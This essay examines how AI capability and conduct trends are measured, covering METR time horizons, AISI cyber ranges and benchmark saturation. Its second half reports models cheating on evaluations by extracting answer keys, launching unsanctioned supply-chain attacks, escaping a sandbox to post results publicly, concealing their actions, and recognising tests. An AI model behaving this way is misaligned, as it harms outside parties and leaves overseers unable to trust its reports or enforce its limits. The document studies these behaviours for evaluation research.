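METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

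probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 completes 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 48 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can reliably do half a day's work, and it doesn't describe how long the model takes.

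The original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by several groups were closer to four months. METR said that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

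Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If models improved steadily, their time horizons would therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then more slowly. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, had one of about 40 minutes in December 2024, so some of the growth in between probably took less improvement in ability than it seems. This can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

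The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

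One way to check for a break is to extend the trend from GPT-5, which had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. This table uses a doubling time of four months for the lower forecast and 89 days for the higher one:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Forecast from GPT-5 | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 10–15 hours | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March | 12–19 hours | At least 16 hours |
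| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 22–44 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

These forecasts are rough, partly because METR corrected its method in March and lowered recent values by up to 20%. The measurements are rougher, with METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 running from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit.

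METR reported only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers higher values unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. The true value could be 17 hours, which is on trend, or 100, which would be an enormous jump. Marcus objects that this ceiling applies only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% or 95%. Those stricter thresholds would be informative, but they measure reliability on shorter tasks and can't show how well a model does on longer ones.

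### Three horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem: it cheated. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

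When METR counted these attempts as failures, its standard practice, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded them, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because some of the most informative long tasks had no results left. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. The forecast was 22 to 44 hours, so the model was below trend by the first method, above it by the second and far above it by the third.

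None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Counting these attempts as successes treats finding the answer key as the same as doing the work. METR did not consider any of the three values robust.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge a model when a test fails, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't be used as evidence that Sol stayed on trend.

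METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), says some abilities continued to improve exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

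### Longer tasks in tests than at work

Results from inside OpenAI suggest that time horizons are much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

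These figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's horizons. If METR's curve holds and the tasks in each group cluster around the middle of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That rise implies a doubling time of about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, although the October horizon is far below the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Both 80% figures are extrapolations to well below the shortest tasks in the data, so they could be badly wrong.

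In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI, with some from Google and little from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. Even so, the data show that a model can stay on trend in METR's tests while people who need reliable results notice much less improvement.

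### Hacking and hard mathematics

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar measure for hacking, and on that measure the models of spring 2026 did exceed the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks models could complete fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the earlier rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend, and two models are too few to establish one.

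AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the model has to break into. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and no model completed it until April 2026. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a range that no model had completed before.

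Gradual improvement on each step can lead to a first complete success, as on other long tasks. A model that gets 90% of steps right and can't recover from mistakes completes all 32 steps about 3% of the time. At 95% it completes them 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time. Real attacks are more complicated, but a first completed run doesn't establish that a model changed abruptly. AISI cautions that its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems.

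Scores rose most sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems published by Epoch. The best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and Epoch replaced it in June 2026 with a corrected set of 43 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The early score may have been too low, because a wrong answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate, 21 of its original problems were faulty. Even if the best model of July 2025 had correctly solved all 21, its true score would have been less than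 50%, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

But the rise doesn't require a sudden change in capability. In the invented ECI example, a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 goes from 5% to 95% while capability rises by 20 points. At the recent rate of 16 points a year, that takes 15 months, about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4 took. Steady progress on Epoch's index can therefore produce a rapid rise in Tier 4 scores, because models pass quickly through the range that any single test can measure.

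### Steady growth and large steps

Models come out at intervals, so even perfectly steady growth reaches users in steps. If the horizon doubles every D months, two models released m months apart differ by a factor of 2^(m/D). For several gaps and doubling times, this gives:

| Months between models | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
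| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17 |

With a four-month doubling time, a user who replaces a six-month-old model gets one that can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. The user may reasonably call this a jump, although the trend hasn't changed. Plotting horizons in hours adds to the impression, because a doubling adds 4 hours to a 4-hour horizon and 16 hours to a 16-hour one. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of the horizon before looking for an acceleration.

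Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon in the middle of the range forecast from GPT-5, six months earlier. It seemed well ahead of schedule when compared with GPT-5.2, the previous leader on METR's chart. Its horizon was twice as long after only two months, while a four-month doubling time would give a factor of 1.4. Part of the gain over GPT-5.2 could be noise in either measurement.

Companies can also make the steps between public models larger by holding models back. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a company uses several generations internally and releases only the last, the public sees all the improvement at once. A graph of capability by release date then shows a flat stretch followed by a jump, even if progress inside the company was smooth.

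### Can an index made of benchmarks show a break?

Epoch AI estimates that progress on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and compares this with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Both measures show that progress sped up, but they differ on when and by how much. Epoch's estimate used data through late 2025, well over a year after the change. In simulations, the index could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months, but real data may not follow the simulation's simple assumptions.

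Averaging makes the index much less sensitive to a change in a single ability. If a model is 20 points ahead of trend on one of 40 equally informative benchmarks, and on trend on the rest, its overall score rises by only about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in Gemini 3 Pro's score. A large gain in hacking could therefore have little effect on the index, which may be part of the reason Mythos Preview was well above AISI's trends but close to Epoch's. An ability that no benchmark covers doesn't affect the index.

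A break from trend across all abilities would be easier to detect, unless the new models scored near the ceiling of even the hardest benchmarks. Epoch can keep adding harder benchmarks, but the difficulty of each one is uncertain until several models have scored between its floor and ceiling.

The index also depends on which models researchers include. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which included unreleased models. Epoch's public data show no similar speedup. At 1.9 times the usual rate, the best public score would have risen from Gemini 3 Pro's 154 in November 2025 to about 175 by September 2026, but Astra scored 167.

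Both results could be correct. Epoch tracks the best model from any company, so Anthropic could have sped up while the overall frontier did not, for example by catching up with a competitor. The two indexes may also use different benchmarks. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

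Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If METR is right, a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

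### What people expected

Forecasters have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast progress on three benchmarks and the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2025 review, the institute found that superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

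In April and May 2026, the institute asked a newer panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Its definition was demanding and required AI to outperform most professionals in almost every non-physical job. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

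Forecasters can make such errors even when models stay on trend. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. She had started from the slower trend since 2019 and raised her forecast a little in case the recent one was faster. Opus 4.6 fits the faster trend well, so she seems to have underestimated the rate of growth rather than missed a break in the trend.

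People who forecast rapid progress have had mixed results too. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI systems that soon take over AI research and then improve very quickly. Naam says it greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Zvi, looking at METR's findings about Anthropic, says the pace of research is several months ahead of the scenario. They disagree partly because Naam measures how reliably agents finish tasks on their own, while Zvi measures how much faster a company improves its models when its researchers use AI.

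## Can conduct, and not only ability, change between generations?

A model's conduct is what it tends to do, out of everything it is able to do. A model may be able to break into a computer but refuse, or be able to admit a mistake but usually hide it. The trends described so far mostly concern ability, but a safety team also needs to know how the next model will behave.

Conduct is harder to establish by testing than ability. One success proves that a model has an ability, but a model can behave well in any number of tests and still misbehave later. A model that misbehaves in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent tests without misbehaving. Given a million similar tasks a day, it would misbehave about 10,000 times.

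There is also less reason to expect a steady trend in conduct than in ability. Developers train each generation to be more capable. Whether a model asks for permission, respects a limit or reports a failure depends on what its training happened to reward, which can change from one release to the next. For example, training a model to persist with hard tasks may also make it carry on when it should stop.

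### Scores that fell as models grew

The early evidence of reversals comes from a public contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes, and none met the criteria for a higher prize.

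In one winning task, Resisting Correction, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. Small models usually copied a misspelt word as written, but larger ones more often fixed the spelling. Copying a word is easy for a large model, so the falling score probably reflects a stronger tendency to write normal text, even when instructed to keep the mistakes.

Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the decline, shows how a prompt can mislead a model. Suppose a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50. It loses $85 on average, so it is a bad bet even if the bettor happens to win. In the prompt's solved examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. A model could therefore learn to judge bets by their odds, which is correct, or by their outcomes, which is not. The two rules gave different answers to the final question. McKenzie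 and colleagues received GPT-4's results on five tasks privately, without details of the model, so they couldn't tell whether its size or its training caused the reversal.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had already found reversals within a single model family. They ran the 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four falling curves U-shaped or flat.

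The researchers suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as judging a bet by its outcome. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model scored no better than the smallest.

McKenzie and colleagues also found the opposite reversal on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the text it is working on. Performance first improved with scale and then got worse. Extending the early trends would have made a developer too pessimistic about six of the 11 tasks and too optimistic about prompt injection, which is a security problem.

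### Narrow training, broad effects

A small amount of extra training can also change a model's conduct. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

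When the researchers altered the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the finetuned model behaved normally on the other questions. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the change. It seems to matter whether the examples show an assistant harming a user who trusts it.

Before publishing, the researchers gave others in the field a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. These raters found the real results highly surprising. A developer who tested the finetuned model only on code would have found the insecure code but missed the other changes in its behavior.

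The effect was strong in GPT-4o and almost absent in the smaller GPT-4o mini, so a trial on the small model would have been falsely reassuring. But size doesn't reliably predict the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported it in models with only half a billion parameters, using other training data such as bad medical advice.

"Emergent" here therefore means that broad misconduct arose from narrow training, whether or not smaller models show it too. The word has a different meaning in "emergent ability".

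Some of the change may be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misconduct as broad but varying a great deal between questions. They found that a model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the narrow finetuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help a developer decide which questions to worry about, but only among those someone has already thought of. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly improved broad conduct while the model learned the narrow task equally well.

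### The same two models, with opposite trends

The UK's AISI provides the clearest comparison of conduct across recent generations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in one of the institute's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack).

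AISI then built a simulation to measure how often OpenAI's models would do the same. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave each model a difficult hacking challenge with a specified target. In the simulation, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another language model simulated the environment, so nothing the tested models did could reach a real system. The researchers ran 100 scenarios five times each and turned off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block such activity.

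Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked a target outside the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though the GPT-5.5 result comes from fewer scenarios.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour. Ten of the scenarios were the ones that had most often brought it out in Astra during early testing, which could make the comparison with Sol unfair, but the effect is small. Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs of those ten scenarios. Even if all 26 were full attacks, its rate in the other 90 scenarios would still be about 27%.

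Differences in ability are harder to rule out. Models often got stuck at an early stage until the run ended, and those runs don't count as attacks even if the model was attempting one. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on a hardened simulated network AISI tested later, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. Some of the increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may therefore come from Astra succeeding at attacks that Sol tried but failed to carry out.

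The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. The standard instructions listed what was in scope but did not explicitly rule out everything else. When the researchers added a line that did, Astra acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs in the ten scenarios, down from 26 of 50.

Astra was better than its predecessors at asking before it acted. In the same ten scenarios, it asked at least once for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. But no person was there to answer, and an automatic message told Astra to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, it treated this message as permission. A developer who measured only how often models ask first would have recorded a clear improvement.

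OpenAI's tests of the same two models showed the opposite trend. One test is based on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

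Both sets of results can be true. A model can learn to respect limits in the situations its developer trains and tests it on and still break them in others. OpenAI later revised the system card to explain how some of its tests relate to Astra's training, and to warn that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Because the two sets of results disagree, forecasters also have no single rate of overstepping limits to plot against model size or release date.

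### Conduct that appears only in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a change in behavior that the company's tests had missed altogether. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. A new internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, often kept trying to get past those limits.

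In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public site. The model therefore spent about an hour looking for a way out of the sandbox, found one and posted the results on the public site. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. As in AISI's simulation, ability and conduct are hard to separate, because a less able model might have kept trying and still failed.

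Some of the misconduct may have come from poor memory. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer. A model can break a rule it has forgotten without having become more likely to break rules it remembers.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to misbehave. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each action. It will break at least one rule in about 5% of 50-action tests, but in about 86% of runs with 2,000 actions. A developer who moved from short tests to long use would see what looked like a sudden change in conduct, even though the model's tendency at each action was the same.

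OpenAI noticed the problem because it had given only a limited group of employees access and was monitoring them. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access. The episode is good evidence for Wang's claim that tests tuned on earlier models can miss a change in conduct, though OpenAI did notice the change once the model was in use.

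### When the tests worked

Two months later, OpenAI found a change in a model's conduct during internal tests, before release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

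The failure to disclose is close to the misleading omission that Wang imagined, but in this case the tests detected it. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model weeks earlier. By the company's own measurements, conduct improved from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, then got worse in GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points to a possible cause. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task became difficult, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. If that was the cause, OpenAI made one kind of conduct worse while trying to improve another.

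The decision is a counterexample to the idea that developers won't notice a change. But OpenAI had good reason to test for this one, because it had spent the summer dealing with models that exceeded their limits. The episode shows that tests can catch a known kind of misconduct when it gets worse, which is easier than catching a new kind. AISI makes a similar point about its own simulation, which it based on past incidents. It describes detecting failures not seen in any earlier model as an urgent and open technical question.

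### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving in a test much as it does in real use. That is becoming less safe to assume, because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

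A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, because it has learned that testers penalise misconduct, or worse, because it has concluded that its actions have no real consequences. Souly and colleagues believe the second effect may have caused some of Astra's attacks. They still find the results concerning, partly because models have done similar things outside simulations.

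### From a thousand queries to a million

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests and in use, a test may be too small to reveal rare misconduct. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how a model will behave over many more queries than a developer can test.

An ordinary test takes one answer to each query and records whether it was bad. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each query produces a bad answer, even if that probability is tiny. They could do this by sampling an enormous number of answers, but they mostly calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to a specific harmful text or to a key word in it. They then look at the most dangerous queries. If p(n) is the probability for the worst query that one would expect to find among n, their forecast has the form:

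−ln p(n) = K · n^(−d)

K and d are positive constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods.

For an invented example, suppose that the worst query in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in a thousand has a chance of one in 10,000. The formula then gives:

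| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer from the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who ran an ordinary test with 1,000 of these queries would almost certainly see no bad answers. The forecast is that some queries in real use will still produce bad answers fairly often. The developer can also estimate the chance of at least one bad answer across all n queries, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i gets a bad answer.

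Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, using queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit those instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low, which gives developers false confidence, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also report successful forecasts of power-seeking actions.

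The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. One reason for the large errors is that the fit depends on only ten queries, so a slightly different test set can change it a lot.

The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use. Users may find new ways to misuse a model after its release, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The method uses a small number of queries to forecast how the same model will behave over a large number. The next model will have different probabilities of misconduct, so its developer has to measure them again, and can do so only for misconduct that somebody has already defined.

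## How could tests give earlier warning?

Tests tuned on current models can miss a change in four ways: scores may stay near the minimum, scores may already be near the maximum, no item may cover the new behaviour, or a proxy may stop tracking what it stands for. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, but none covers all four.

### Seeing below the floor

When every current model scores near zero, testers can give partial credit or make enough attempts to catch rare successes, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, reliably catching a success takes about 3,000 attempts, which is cheap for short questions but very expensive for tasks that take hours. METR makes about eight attempts at each of its tasks. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 92% chance of failing all eight, and would then look the same as a model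 with no chance of success.

On long tasks, testers could count completed steps instead. If one model gets stuck at step 10 of AISI's 32-step network attack and its successor reaches step 25, the successor has clearly improved, although both failed. The count is less useful if one step is much harder than the others, because successive models would all stop there and the count wouldn't show how close they were to getting past it.

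Finetuning a current model on examples of a task can show whether it is close to having the skill. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, this gave warning of skills that emerged with at most about four times as much compute. Developers need examples of good solutions, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. If the skill is dangerous, finetuning also creates a more dangerous model that developers have to keep secure.

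### Watching a model while it trains

Developers can test checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished model. Long gaps between finished models can hide when a score started to rise, and testing checkpoints helps fill those gaps. Suppose a training run lasts 100 days and a harmful skill appears on day 71. Testing a checkpoint every ten days could reveal the skill on day 80 instead of day 100 or later, in time for the developer to tighten security or stop the run.

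The main weakness is that pretraining checkpoints lack the post-training and tools that produced many of the large gains of recent years. A developer could give each checkpoint a short version of the post-training, but the full version might still change the model's abilities or behavior. Outsiders can't run these tests unless the developer gives them access.

Internal progress measures, like those of Nanda and colleagues and of Howe, could give warning before any score changes. But researchers first have to know how a network performs the skill, and nobody yet knows how networks perform hacking or deception, so developers can't yet rely on this method for the skills that worry them most.

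### Tasks with room at the top

Testers can avoid the ceiling by writing tasks well beyond the abilities of the best current model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual way of designing reasoning benchmarks no longer works. Classic tasks use only text, take experts a few hours at most, are easy to grade, and are harder for AI than for experts. Epoch advises giving up at least one of these features.

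The least expensive option is to stop limiting tests to text. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked them which step first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks could include a series of card games, in which a good player should improve with experience, or writing a C compiler as efficient as the ones people use. For work that is hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using institutions where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Law reviews and short-story contests could judge AI submissions in a similar way.

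Finally, testers can set tasks that no person has completed. Epoch collects open mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. Other tests have no natural maximum, such as PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI system can post-train other models.

A test's room for higher scores can disappear in a single release. Earlier models scored less than 40% on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of many things in a long text, but Claude Mythos scored 80%. Very hard tasks can also hide progress because models score near zero on them, so a suite needs tasks at many levels of difficulty. Once somebody publishes a solution to an open problem, later models may have seen it in training.

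Human baselines cost more as tasks get longer. Suppose METR wanted two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. That would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or about $1 million at $300 an hour, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If models' time horizons double every four months, the length of the tasks and the cost of the baselines have to double every four months too.

The delay may be worse than the cost. If the best model has a 12-hour horizon when work on the suite begins, and the work takes eight months, the best model will have a 48-hour horizon by the time the suite is ready, and the tasks will already be too short. Testers can do without baselines by using problems that nobody has solved, but then they can't express the results as a time horizon.

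### When a low score is no longer available

The ceiling causes a particular problem for safety teams, who have often used hard tests to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They choose a task that is easier than doing real harm, so a model that fails it despite good prompting and tools very probably can't do the harm either. Once a model passes, the test can no longer show that it is too weak to be dangerous. But passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because the task is easier than doing the harm.

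Hacking tests may have reached this point first. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, the security company Armadin had concluded by the end of 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated", after its AI agents beat all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in calling free tests useless, and it used extra training and human expertise to get its results. Some newer tests still show differences between models, including the hardened AISI network on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

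Armadin's co-founder, David Slater, also says that existing tests cover only the basics and come nowhere near measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Several companies are trying to build tests that measure this. In June 2026 the testing lab Irregular released a benchmark in which models must run code on another machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network.

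Slater also wants new tests to measure the effort and cost of an attack. Cost can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, so measuring it would help show improvement beyond that ceiling. If one model needs $1,000 of computing to break into a network and the next needs $20, a test that records only success would not show the change. But more realistic tests are harder to run safely. Slater told Axios that models try to escape from test environments, using any access keys they find there.

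Benchmarks for AI research have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no. People who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that no benchmark covers, but 16 employees of the developer are a small group and not independent.

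### An index as an alarm

Epoch's capabilities index can still show improvement after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings, so it could warn of faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with a program that fits two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the best models' scores over time. The program chooses the breakpoint and reports an acceleration if the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

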